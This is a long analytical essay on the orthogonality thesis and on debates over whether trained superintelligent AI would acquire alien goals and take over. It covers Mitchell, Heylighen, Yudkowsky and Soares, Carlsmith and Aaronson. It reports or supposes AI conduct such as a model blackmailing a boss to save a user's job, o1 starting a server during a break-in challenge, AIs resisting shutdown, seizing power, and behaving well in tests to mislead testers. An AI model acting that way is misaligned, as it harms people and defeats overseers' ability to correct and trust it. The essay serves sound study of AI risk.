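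This reading treats the thesis as a description of how AI is built, in which engineers first produce the intelligence and then add a goal. It differs from the mistake of expecting random goals, which nobody chose, because it assumes the machine has no goal until somebody chooses one. The danger is then that the person will choose badly, as King Midas did.

Bostrom's thesis is about finished agents and doesn't specify the order in which anyone assembles their parts. Each point on his graph combines a level of intelligence with a final goal, so a superintelligence with no goal is not on the graph. Such a machine also fits poorly with the definition of intelligence that Mitchell quoted from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an intelligent entity chooses actions that it can expect "to achieve its objectives". In his fourth footnote, Bostrom denies that the thesis makes it easy to give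 a superintelligence a chosen goal.

The blueprint predates Mitchell. Armstrong wrote in the abstract of his paper's forum version that if humans can build human-level AIs, "we can build them with any goal". In his argument about oracles, he also attached a goal to a machine that had only answered questions. He did this to prove that a superintelligence with that goal could exist, but a reader could take the design for a plan to build one. Other writers spoke of "loading" goals into intelligent systems, which prompted Garfinkel's idea of process orthogonality.

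Even MIRI's reply to Cegłowski partly assumes that a designer writes down an AI's goal. It predicted that AI systems would not be unambitious by default, because "maximization is easier to specify than laziness". It is less clear that this reason applies to training, where developers reward behavior and find out afterward what they have produced.

In an example from Mitchell's column, a programmer connected a Roomba vacuum to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions detected by the front bumper. The Roomba learned to drive backward, which was neither a goal anyone had given it nor a random behavior.

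She wrote that human intelligence is "deeply interconnected" with goals, values, a sense of self and a particular social and cultural setting. She knew of nothing in psychology or neuroscience to support the idea of an intelligence without them, and added that belief in a "pure intelligence" had already led to many failed predictions about AI. She therefore thought it much more likely that a generally intelligent machine's goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing, as human goals do.

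If this account is correct, children develop intelligence and values together. A child learns to understand people by caring about them, and that understanding changes what the child cares about. If machines develop in the same way, process orthogonality is false, and engineers cannot build a superintelligence first and choose its goal later. Ngo had reached a similar view of machine learning from the engineering side.

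The orthogonality thesis could still be true if Mitchell is right about this, because different upbringings produce different values. To refute the thesis, Mitchell would need to show that no upbringing could produce a highly intelligent agent that wanted paperclips. The human evidence cannot establish this, since it all comes from one species whose members have similar brains. It is better evidence about machines that resemble people or learn from them, which are the machines a forecast has to cover.

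Her conclusion is also less comforting than it may sound, because if developers cannot easily insert goals, they cannot easily insert good ones. People who fear misalignment mostly agree with her about this, and it is one of the reasons they are worried. A superintelligence that developed its own values would be reassuring only if there were some reason to expect those values to be good.

Some of the disagreement may be about the word "intelligent". *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on a public debate between the two, interprets Russell as using the word for an ability to influence the future in the service of many different goals, and Mitchell as using it for a "friendly aliveness". If Mitchell did mean that, an intelligent paperclip maximizer would be impossible by definition. But her argument in the column doesn't depend on this definition, because she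 presents the link between intelligence and values as a finding about humans. The commentary also reports Russell as saying that powerful AI "could plausibly" have harmful goals, which is a stronger claim than the thesis makes.

### Heylighen and relevance

Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, published *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* in August 2026, when he could point to language models in everyday use. He defined the thesis as the claim that "in theory, an intelligent agent could pursue any goal", however bizarre. In his conclusion he drops "could" and states the thesis more strongly, as the claim that the goals of an intelligent system "are independent of its knowledge or intelligence".

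He argued that the thesis "does not apply" to language models because they learn human values along with human knowledge. A model learns to continue text that people wrote, and most writers try to say things their readers will find true and acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong". It does this without first working out every possible continuation and then consulting a separate list of values.

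Heylighen then imagined asking a very capable model to design a system that maximizes paperclip production. The model might consider new molecular techniques, including some that could turn living tissue into paperclips. He put the probability that it would propose using human flesh at zero, because nothing in its training would make this a plausible next step. He allowed one possible exception, if its training data included the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment.

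Zero is too low, as other parts of the paper show. Heylighen discussed users who trick models into ignoring their ethical training, and a hypothetical model that tries to save a user's job by finding material to blackmail the boss. If models need guardrails against such plans, their training texts have not made harmful steps impossible. Experiments are needed to measure how often models take such steps.

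Even a perfectly well-behaved language model would not be a counterexample to the thesis, which allows for intelligent machines with good values. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* made this point about GPT-4 in response to an objection by Scott Aaronson. The commenter granted that the model's goals and intelligence were "not strictly orthogonal", because it had learned from human text, but understood the thesis to mean only that nothing guarantees such a connection in every system.

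A model that has absorbed human values may still not want what those values recommend. If Anyone Builds It illustrates the difference with carpentry, which one person learns to get a table and a neighbor learns for pleasure. An agent could likewise understand kindness for the sake of some other goal. Heylighen thought that language models have no goals of their own and act on goals from users' prompts. This is close to the machine that Mitchell thought science gave no reason to believe in, although Heylighen's version has also absorbed human values.

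His other argument is more ambitious because it is about any intelligence, not just language models. It uses the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a machine can tell which of countless facts and possible events matter to what it is doing. The argument goes as follows:

1. If an agent has *b* options at each step, there are *b*<sup>*n*</sup> possible sequences of *n* steps.
2. This number quickly becomes too large for any computer. With about 30 moves available on each of 60 turns, a chess game has about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms.
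3. An intelligent agent therefore cannot examine every possibility and must ignore nearly all of them without looking.
4. To ignore the right ones, it needs a way of recognizing what is relevant, and this has to work at each step, long before the final result is known.
5. In living things, values do this work. Pain, disgust and fear direct an animal's attention to what affects its survival.
6. An agent whose values were separate from its intelligence would have no such guide, and would drown in possibilities.

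Heylighen applied this to a machine that tries to remove every obstacle to making paperclips. It would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and much else, every strategy against each, and how the strategies interact. For instance, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites creates a problem with rust. More computing power would not help, because all the matter in the universe could not process that many combinations.

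### Relevant to what?

The argument is right that exhaustive search is hopeless, so some way of filtering options is essential to intelligence. An agent with 30 options at each of ten steps faces about 590 trillion sequences, but only 1,024 if it can pick out the two most promising options each time.

But the filter doesn't have to contain human values, because what counts as relevant depends on the goal. An agent that wants paperclips needs to notice steel prices and can ignore sunsets, and the same arithmetic applies to it and to an agent that wants to help people. Chess programs play superbly without examining 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences because they can estimate which positions are promising. In Ngo's example, a program becomes very good at losing when someone reverses its scores, which shows that one search method can serve opposite goals.

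Heylighen could reply that chess is a small, orderly domain whose rules of thumb don't carry over to the real world. He could also use this reply against Yudkowsky's thought experiment in which aliens pay people for paperclips. Those people would draw on a lifetime of human concerns to recognize what matters in an unfamiliar situation, so their success doesn't show that a mind without those concerns would succeed.

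Heylighen's argument that intelligence needs values is a serious reply to anyone who pictures a superintelligence as a blank calculator with one number to maximize, but the orthogonality thesis doesn't require that picture. An agent could have curiosity, caution and thousands of learned hunches, and use them all to make paperclips. Heylighen defined values broadly, as any criteria for preferring one option to another, so those hunches would count as values. Intelligence does need values in that sense, but they need not be final goals, and Bostrom's claim was only about final goals.

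The thesis also doesn't require the agent to find the best possible plan. In the strong form, a goal creates no difficulty beyond its "computational tractability", meaning how feasible it is to work out how to achieve it. Even if nobody can plan for every obstacle to making paperclips, human manufacturers still make them. A machine could also do great harm by dealing with only the few obstacles that matter most.

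The argument would refute the possibility claim only if every workable sense of relevance came with humane final goals. But Heylighen thought natural selection had given animals their sense of relevance and had also made them selfish. He ended the paper by warning that AI agents able to copy themselves might evolve values that conflict with human ones, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous than a computer virus. Such agents could be hostile to people even though their values and intelligence had developed together.

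The relevance argument is more useful as part of a forecast. If learning from people is by far the easiest way for a machine to acquire a sense of what matters, then most capable machines will learn from people and may pick up some of their values. This would make a pure paperclip maximizer less likely, but not impossible.

### What the case for danger needs

The critics can answer all of this by granting that the thesis is only a claim about possibility, which cannot support a prediction of catastrophe by itself. Anyone predicting catastrophe needs further claims about real AI, and Cegłowski, Mitchell and Heylighen were attacking those claims, even if they sometimes gave them the wrong name.

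Supporters state the further claims openly. Bensinger and colleagues wrote that a superintelligence is very likely to show goal-oriented behavior and to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Cegłowski's example of the idle roommate is an objection to the first claim. Mitchell's account of upbringing and Heylighen's account of learning from text concern whether the goals will be wrong, and Heylighen's endless list of obstacles concerns whether wrong goals would be lethal.

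An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on these claims. Someone who gives each claim a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it are true, should put the chance of all three at about 0.73. If Heylighen persuades this person to lower the probability of wrong goals to 0.1, the result falls to about 0.08, and the person can still believe the orthogonality thesis.

Defenders of the thesis sometimes answer a forecast with a claim about what is possible. When Cegłowski said that complex motives were likely, MIRI's author replied that simple goals were "perfectly possible". That reply defends the thesis but doesn't rebut Cegłowski's forecast. The author responded better to Cegłowski's example of a brilliant roommate with no ambition, arguing that companies can profit from machines that solve more problems and have no comparable incentive to build one that only plays games.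 This argument at least gives a reason to expect ambitious machines.

Several people responded to Cooper's *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* by saying that the danger came from orthogonality combined with instrumental convergence. Four years later, Cooper, writing as Arepo (2026), argued in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that instrumental convergence is too vague to yield real predictions, yet carries "a lot of implicit weight" in forecasts of an AI takeover. Whether or not the criticism is right, those forecasts do use instrumental convergence as a premise.

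These critics also need evidence for their own forecasts. Cegłowski used a robot from a cartoon and a single roommate as examples. Mitchell drew on human psychology, but it is uncertain how far that applies to machines. Heylighen had the most direct evidence because he was describing systems that exist, though he extended his conclusion to systems that don't. Mitchell was the most cautious in her conclusions. She thought that without a better understanding of intelligence, "we cannot even define the problem, much less find a solution", which is a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety as well as of doom.

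## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its press coverage

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that a superintelligence would have the wrong goals. They predict alien goals, meaning goals that no human would hold for their own sake. A journalist who reports that "doomers predict alien goals" is therefore right about these two, but would be wrong to add that they infer this from the orthogonality thesis, because their argument is about training.

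Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim in the book is that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Bensinger and colleagues put a similar condition on their forecast of extinction, which assumes "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Both groups estimate how likely a goal is given a way of building the machine, a condition the orthogonality thesis does not contain.

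### From training to strange goals

The argument begins with how little engineers know about what they have made. Soares started there when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him for the basic argument that AI will kill everyone. He described a model's internal numbers to the political scientist Yascha Mounk as "essentially trillions of knobs", which a computer adjusts trillions of times. People understand the process that turns the knobs, but nobody knows quite why the resulting machine can hold a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not crafted". As Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare, they compare engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will affect its behavior.

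Not knowing how a machine works is not by itself a reason to expect it to have strange goals. Parents can't read their children's genes, yet most children develop recognizably human goals. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need to explain how training affects a machine's motives.

They first argue that training gives a machine goals of some kind. The chess program Stockfish defends its pieces, lays traps and wins, and they describe it as "wanting" to win without supposing that it has feelings. They write that a mind trained to succeed "is being trained to want". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells one of their examples, in which OpenAI's model o1 had to retrieve files by breaking into computer systems. The programmers had mistakenly left one server switched off, but o1 found an open port, started the server and completed the challenge. This is evidence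 of persistence but not of a strange goal, since o1 was working on the task its testers had set.

The book introduces strange goals in its fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". Training rewards a system's behavior, whatever motive produced it. Developers who want a helpful AI have to reward something they can observe, such as people's approval of its answers. A system that wants to help people will earn approval, but so will one that wants only the approval, or one with an odder drive that happens to produce the same answers. One objection the chapter covers, according to *Resources for Chapter 4* on the book's website, is that training would remove the wrong motives because they would be a disadvantage. If the chapter's argument is right, a wrong motive is no disadvantage as long as it leads to the right behavior during training.

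One can see how much this step establishes by treating training as a simple filter. Let A be the motive of helping people and B the motive of winning their approval:

Odds of A against B after training = odds before training × P(high scores | A) / P(high scores | B)

If both motives earn equally high scores, the fraction equals 1 and the filter leaves the odds unchanged. The odds then depend only on how likely the training method is to produce each motive. Suppose one helpful motive and 99 strange ones would all earn the same scores. If training is equally likely to produce each of them, the system has a 1% chance of ending up helpful. If training is a thousand times as likely to produce the helpful motive as any one of the others, the chance is about 91%.

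Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires something closer to the 1% case. They hold that a superintelligence's preferences will be complicated, almost impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". According to the AI Frontiers summary, this is partly because only a "vanishingly narrow set" of drives would suit human flourishing in all circumstances. This is a better version of the argument from the space of possible minds because it concerns the drives that a particular process might produce, but it still requires some account of which drives the process favors.

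Motives that produce the same behavior in training can lead to different behavior once a system has more power. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI that learned to seek people's approval and discovers that it can get more by drugging them until they express happiness. The system might also have an unforeseen preference and satisfy it with something that has nothing to do with people. It could harm people without hating them, just as humans destroy orangutans' forests for the land even though most people wish orangutans well.

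### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on human evolution, the one case in which a process of selection is known to have produced highly intelligent minds. In prehistoric times, people who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive and have children. People evolved a taste for sugar rather than a desire for calories, and for a long time both would have led them to the same food. Once people had more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. Contraception similarly lets people satisfy their desire for sex without reproducing.

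Someone who knew only that natural selection favors survival and reproduction would be unlikely to predict the peacock's large, colorful tail, which attracts predators and slows the bird's escape. AI Frontiers likewise concludes that a trained AI's preferences "could seem quite random and nonsensical to us". This is a claim about how the preferences could look to people, and preferences that look random can still have causes. A taste for sucralose looks nutritionally pointless, but it exists because sugar was once useful to people. Luck plays some part in which traits spread, but the prediction is not that an AI's goals will be chosen at random.

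The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens or how far the two diverge. People still eat nourishing food and look after their children, so their drives are still partly connected to what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a partial connection is not enough when the mind is very powerful, but that is a claim about power, and the history of human appetites does not establish it.

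AI development also differs from evolution. Kraus points out that no engineer paused evolution to check its progress, invent clever tests and make changes. Nor did evolution involve companies that had to sell useful products and obey the law. The LessWrong post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* replaces natural selection with selective breeding, since developers train a model for particular tasks. Breeders have an aim and can stop using animals that work against it. But they still choose animals by traits they can observe, so the analogy makes the book's conclusion less likely without removing the main step in its argument.

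A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum rejected that step in *review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, finding it "far more natural" to assume that a system will prefer to do what people trained it to do than something vastly different and more harmful. The critic also wanted examples of such misalignment that had already occurred. In terms of the filter, the critic is claiming that the helpful motive starts with much better odds. That might be true, but intuitions about what is natural can be wrong. Selecting for well-fed people would once have seemed likely to produce a desire for nourishment rather than a taste for sugar.

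### The birds and the titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss orthogonality separately, on a page of the If Anyone Builds It website. The page opens with two birds talking, continuing a story from the book's fifth chapter. The birds are aliens whose species evolved to feel that a nest is "correct" if it contains a prime number of stones. The boy-bird worries that if other aliens don't care about this, correct nests must be arbitrary.

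The girl-bird answers that thirteen stones really are correct and nine are not. An alien with other interests does not disagree with her about nests, just as an alien without a sense of humor doesn't prove that no jokes are funny. The humorless alien could learn to calculate which jokes the birds would laugh at, but it still would not be delighted by them.

She also questions the word "arbitrary". The boy-bird loves vanilla seed and cannot use willpower to prefer chocolate, so his taste is not arbitrary in the sense of being a whim. But he also couldn't use logic to persuade an alien to share it. A goal can therefore be firmly fixed in one mind and have no influence on another without being random.

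The boy-bird then makes a better argument. He says advanced aliens would be so rich that they could spare the few resources needed for correct nests and joke books. The girl-bird replies that he is imagining aliens who care slightly about nests but are unwilling to spend resources on them, while she means aliens who don't care at all. They might want to change themselves, but they would have no reason to make the changes he has in mind. Her reply also applies to the hope some people have that a superintelligence would set aside a small share of its resources for humanity, because it would need some motive to give even that.

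At the end, the girl-bird makes some forecasts. She can imagine love and friendship arising in quite a few evolved species, because they seem less complicated and accidental to her than humor. She is less hopeful about a machine that aliens might create by accident, because building a machine is so different from biological evolution. She bases these forecasts on the process that produces the mind, not on the orthogonality thesis, though a careless reader could take them as part of the thesis because they appear on a page about it.

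The page then adapts Yudkowsky's argument about people paid to make paperclips, replacing the paperclips with microscopic titanium cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who has to sell cubes to feed a family. That person would not stop out of boredom unless something more interesting paid just as well. A mind that simply did whatever led to the most cubes would not stop out of boredom either.

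Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that such a machine could "ace a written exam on ethics" and would probably become much better than people at working out which action is most moral. It would still choose whichever action produces the most cubes. This is their reply to people who think it would be stupid for a superintelligence to pursue something dull. If humans call the machine's goal arbitrary, it can say the same of theirs.

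Just before giving this argument, Yudkowsky and Soares write that it leaves open how difficult it would be to give an AI a particular objective. In parentheses, they mention the fourth chapter's claim that training favors complex, weird and unintended preferences, and say that "that point isn't related to the orthogonality thesis".

This separates the two arguments very clearly, but it appears online, so someone who reads only the printed book may miss it. The same page also repeats an old source of confusion. Yudkowsky and Soares first explain "orthogonal" as meaning that intelligence and ultimate wants "vary separately", which sounds like statistical independence. They then give a more careful version that includes the words "in principle".

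### Which argument journalists and reviewers credited

Kevin Roose explained orthogonality correctly in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a profile of Yudkowsky that The New York Times published four days before the book came out. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*. Roose describes orthogonality as the notion that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, and that an AI "would not automatically get friendlier as it got smarter". The word "automatically" is accurate because orthogonality rules out a guarantee that intelligence brings kindness, but leaves open how friendly a smart machine is likely to be.

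Roose gives orthogonality as one reason Yudkowsky came to think that building friendly AI would be difficult, if not impossible. That is fair, since there would be little left to do if machines became kind simply by becoming smart. But the lack of an automatic solution doesn't show how hard the problem is.

The profile then explains instrumental convergence with the paperclip maximizer and mentions Yudkowsky's complaint that the popular story misunderstands his idea. It does not include the argument from training. Roose says near the end that AI companies don't really understand how their models work or how to control them, but he doesn't connect this with strange goals. A reader who later heard that Yudkowsky expects alien goals might well attribute the prediction to orthogonality, the only idea in the profile about what an AI would want.

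One exchange in the profile shows why the two arguments need different evidence. Roose asked whether progress in studying the inner workings of AI models had weakened Yudkowsky's case. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated "any of these underlying theories", and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed their mind about rocks falling off cliffs. The comparison suits the orthogonality thesis, because a few well-behaved machines cannot refute a claim that a badly behaved one is possible. It suits the training argument less well, because researchers can investigate how trained systems turn out, and good results should count against a prediction of bad ones.

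Other writers credited the argument that the book actually makes:

| Piece | Reason given for strange goals | Treatment of orthogonality |
|---|---|---|
| Roose, The New York Times | None | Correct definition |
| Wood, The Spectator | Training | No mention |
| AI Frontiers | Training and evolution | No mention |
| Kraus, Lawfare | Training and evolution | No mention |

Paul Wood's review for the World edition of The Spectator, *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence*, comes closest to simply saying that doomers predict alien goals. Wood writes that a superintelligence "would have its own, utterly foreign goals". He attributes this view to the book's authors, and "would" matches their confidence. The sentence follows a quotation that includes "You don't get what you train for", so readers can see the basis for the prediction.

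Wood also talked to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who dismissed the book's scenario as "crap" and told him that AI has no goals of its own. This is an objection to the book's claim that training for success produces wants. If Brooks were right about every machine people will ever train, the book's forecast of strange goals would fail. But Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" in a modest sense that applies even to Stockfish, which makes his objection harder to sustain.

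In a hostile review titled *The end is nigh*, The Spectator's British edition warned that the book's plan for stopping AI research could start a nuclear war. That risk might be a good reason to reject the plan, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligence would want.

Kraus criticizes the book more fully, without relying on the orthogonality thesis. He considers the risk of extinction unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. He also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubts about their analogies with more analogies. They note, for example, that nuclear weapons cannot copy or improve themselves, whereas a superintelligence might. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while AI has so far developed mostly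 from comparatively harmless chat assistants.

The economist Robin Hanson read the book on publication day and paraphrased its core argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. In his paraphrase, knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind "tells you little about what it will want" in other circumstances. This is also an argument about training, but being unable to predict what an AI will want doesn't by itself show that it will want something terrible. To conclude that disaster is nearly certain, one must also assume that nearly all the goals it might have are bad.

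In *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier complained more generally that the book was less coherent than the authors' earlier writing, with "premises that aren't fully explained".

### Carlsmith's reply: strange motives and safe behavior

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote the premises out. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows:

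1. AIs that people build with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such AIs want most is a world that humans would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI with these drives will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

If all three premises are true, building a superintelligence with current techniques leads to disaster. The orthogonality thesis is not one of the premises. It would matter only as a reply to the objection that a superintelligence would be too wise to keep its strange drives, and Carlsmith doesn't make that objection.

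Carlsmith has some doubts about the first premise. Evolution could not have made early humans care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. A language model learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before developers start shaping its motives. Carlsmith grants that a machine can understand a concept without caring about it, but thinks early understanding makes the concept more likely to become part of its motives. In terms of the filter, early understanding improves the starting odds of the motives that developers want. He still finds it quite plausible that AI motives are, and will remain, strange underneath, and most of the essay is about what would follow if they are.

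Carlsmith thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares too often assume an AI's motives must be exactly right. He accepts this for an AI that tries to shape the whole long-term future and pursues its aims without limit, because even a small flaw in its values could ruin that future. But he thinks developers can instead aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to "go rogue" (for example, to resist shutdown or take over the world).

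The motives that matter here are about actions, not outcomes. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie. It might refuse to tell one lie now even if refusing will predictably lead it to tell five later, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies, whether its own or everyone's. Similarly, an AI could refuse to seize power even if it didn't share humanity's vision of the future.

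He adds that, on the classic argument for AI takeover, even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over, since it could do more good with more power. Strange goals therefore affect what an AI would do with the world after seizing control, but they don't explain why it would seize control. If developers can build AIs that don't seize control, it matters much less how strange the AIs' preferred futures are.

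Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with many complicated preferences to be ambitious. In their fifth chapter, they argue that "at least one is likely to be open-ended", so the AI could always do a little better by using more matter and energy. The arithmetic supports this if the AI has enough preferences. If it has 50, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the probability that at least one is open-ended is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

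Carlsmith questions two steps in this reasoning. First, an AI might have alien motives but not many of them. It might, for instance, care only about some odd version of reward. Second, one open-ended drive gives an AI a reason to take over, but not necessarily a sufficient one, because its aversion to the necessary actions, or to the consequences of a failed attempt, could outweigh that drive. Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, so any slight benefit would be enough. Carlsmith doubts this for AIs of intermediate ability, especially if people restrict what they can do.

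He therefore asks how an AI would behave on "dangerous inputs", meaning situations that give it a real opportunity to go rogue. He compares such an AI to image classifiers. Certain altered pictures fool classifiers but not people, so classifiers evidently don't recognize cats the way people do. They are still reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those they were trained on. An AI with alien motives might likewise follow instructions in every dangerous situation it actually meets, or do something odd that falls well short of catastrophe.

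In another example, one AI values honesty and a second values "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced honest behavior throughout training. The second AI's motives are alien because the two concepts diverge in some situations. By Carlsmith's reasoning, this becomes a catastrophe only if the AI could go rogue in one of those situations and the divergence leads it to do so.

The number of such situations also matters. If an AI has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing catastrophically in each one, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1% after a thousand situations and over 99.99% after ten million. Carlsmith's partial answer is that people can limit AIs' opportunities as well as shape their motives. He also expects that if a few copies of an AI went rogue, people could use the many others to help deal with them, so a single failure need not be a catastrophe.

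Carlsmith was about to start a job at Anthropic when he published the essay, though he wrote that he spoke only for himself. He doesn't treat the problem as solved. An AI forbidden to lie might find a way to take power without lying. It might behave well in tests to mislead the testers, and alien motives would make its behavior in new situations harder to predict. He thinks relying on smarter-than-human AIs to refuse power when their drives are alien "seems extremely dangerous", and he shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm at having to try.

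According to Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI which accepts correction is a better near-term aim than one with perfect values, but they expect this project to fail too. Kraus reports that part of their reasoning is that an AI weak enough to test safely operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Trusting methods that worked on the weaker AI would be like sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why they expect such a sharp break between the two. If AI improves in smaller steps, developers could learn something at each step about whether strange motives still lead to safe behavior.

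## The dispute since 2023 over what the thesis was meant to say

Yudkowsky and Soares treat orthogonality and their forecast as separate claims, but some people familiar with the earlier texts disagree that defenders of the thesis have always done so. Since 2023, critics and defenders have argued about whether "orthogonality thesis" refers to a claim about possible minds or about the machines people will build.

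### Aaronson's "practically-relevant version"

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), explained why he did not share Yudkowsky's expectation of doom. He was then spending a year at OpenAI, working on making its products safer. He called the orthogonality thesis a "central linchpin" of the case for doom, and wrote that he had only recently realized he rejected it "in its practically-relevant version". At most, he believed in "the Pretty Large Angle Thesis".

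The joke fits the statistical sense of "orthogonal", in which the correlation between two quantities is the cosine of the angle between the arrows that represent them. An angle of 80 degrees gives a correlation of about 0.17, and 60 degrees gives 0.5. Aaronson gave no figure, but he evidently meant that smarter agents tend to have somewhat better goals, with many exceptions.

He accepted the possibility claim, writing that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with an IQ of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he considered this "a nontrivial achievement", because somebody has usually made an effort to separate intelligence and goals that far.

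His main argument was about education:

1. If the practical version is true, learning makes an agent better at getting what it wants but doesn't improve what it wants. Education is then good for those who share one's values, and everyone else is better left ignorant.
2. Education has in fact improved what people want. Aaronson gave it some of the credit for the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women.
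3. The practical version is therefore false.

He allowed for exceptions, such as A. Q. Khan, who he thought should never have learned how to build nuclear weapons.

Aaronson's argument works against the practical version of the thesis if that version covers every mind that learns, including human ones, but someone could hold it for machines alone. People usually start with some sympathy for others, which education can extend to strangers, whereas a machine might start with none. On that view, learning improves children but would only make a paperclip maximizer more dangerous. Aaronson would need evidence about machines to rule this out.

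He also described the Second World War as a "gargantuan, civilization-scale test" of the thesis. He thought the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. One war is a small sample. The Nazis also persecuted Jewish scientists and drove many of them abroad, so the side a scientist worked for is weak evidence of how intelligence affects a person's morals.

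Aaronson was more persuasive about how strange the paperclip maximizer would be. In the usual story, it learns more moral philosophy than any human to deceive people, yet never uses it to question its own goal. "I acknowledge that this is possible," he wrote. "I deny that it's trivial." Someone who forecasts such a machine needs to explain why its learning would not change its goal.

He also had an objection that did not depend on education. One could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful and inoffensive, predicting the next piece of text, both, or neither. Future AIs might likewise have goals that are partial, changeable, or dependent on how one describes the system. In the comments, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that there was no reason to expect a superintelligence to pursue a single goal obsessively.

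Aaronson estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He did not calculate this from his view of orthogonality, and he thought AI was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

### How the qualification disappeared

By April 2023, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog had opened the essay *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* with Aaronson's sentence about education. The sentence contains the words "the practical version", but the caption beneath it describes Aaronson as "explaining why he rejects the orthogonality thesis". The essay then gives Bostrom's definition, so a reader would naturally conclude that Aaronson denied Bostrom's claim. Further down, the blogger quotes Aaronson's acknowledgment that the paperclip maximizer is possible.

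The blogger Bentham's Bulldog made a bolder argument than Aaronson's, and this one does challenge the possibility claim. The argument is that if some things are objectively worth pursuing, a mind vastly more intelligent than any human would discover what they are and pursue them. It would give up making paperclips for the same reason a fully rational person would give up the indifference to pain on future Tuesdays that Parfit imagined. The blogger was unsure, giving the orthogonality thesis about a 50% chance of being true and AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity.

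A commenter replied that a mind can be intelligent without being wise, even if there are objective moral truths. Reasoning makes a mind's beliefs more consistent with one another, but there may be many consistent sets of values, with no mark of the correct one that every mind could recognize. Parfit's man makes no mistake about pain or the calendar. His desires are the problem, and more intelligence would not necessarily correct them. Bentham's Bulldog answered that reasoning can also reveal new truths. Their real disagreement was over this claim, and neither was arguing about how engineers train AI.

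### Aaronson's 2025 debate with Soares

Two years later, Aaronson sounded less certain in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post about a draft of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He wrote that he was unsure whether abilities and goals would be orthogonal "in the sense that will matter in practice". He still doubted some of the book's scenario, but said the book had left him fully convinced that governments should be more cautious about AI.

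The post announced that Aaronson would debate the thesis with Soares that weekend at LessOnline, a Berkeley conference for rationalist bloggers. The day before the debate, a reader objected to the thesis, arguing that making paperclips and curing disease both call for factories and materials science. Aaronson pointed out that this was instrumental convergence, which people worried about AI also believe in. He explained that orthogonality is about the separation of abilities from goals. Applied to humans, it is the belief that having a PhD "doesn't make you any less likely to become a Nazi". He was skeptical of "strong forms" of it but didn't think the answer was obvious.

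Aaronson's definition describes statistical independence. A single brilliant Nazi would establish the human version of Bostrom's claim, and Aaronson had already named two. He could have found some support for his definition on the website for his opponent's book, which says that intelligence and ultimate wants "vary separately" before adding "in principle". Someone who holds that a brilliant Nazi is possible and someone who holds that education makes Nazis rarer could both be right.

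### Belrose's charge and Yudkowsky's answer

Aaronson accepted one version of the thesis and rejected another. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that no version was both true and important. According to the explainer *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, she considers the thesis "either trivial, false, or unintelligible", depending on the interpretation. She finds it trivial if it means only that a brilliant agent with a bad goal could exist, and false if it is about how probable different pairings of intelligence and goals are. She also accused Yudkowsky of rewriting history when he explained which claim he had meant.

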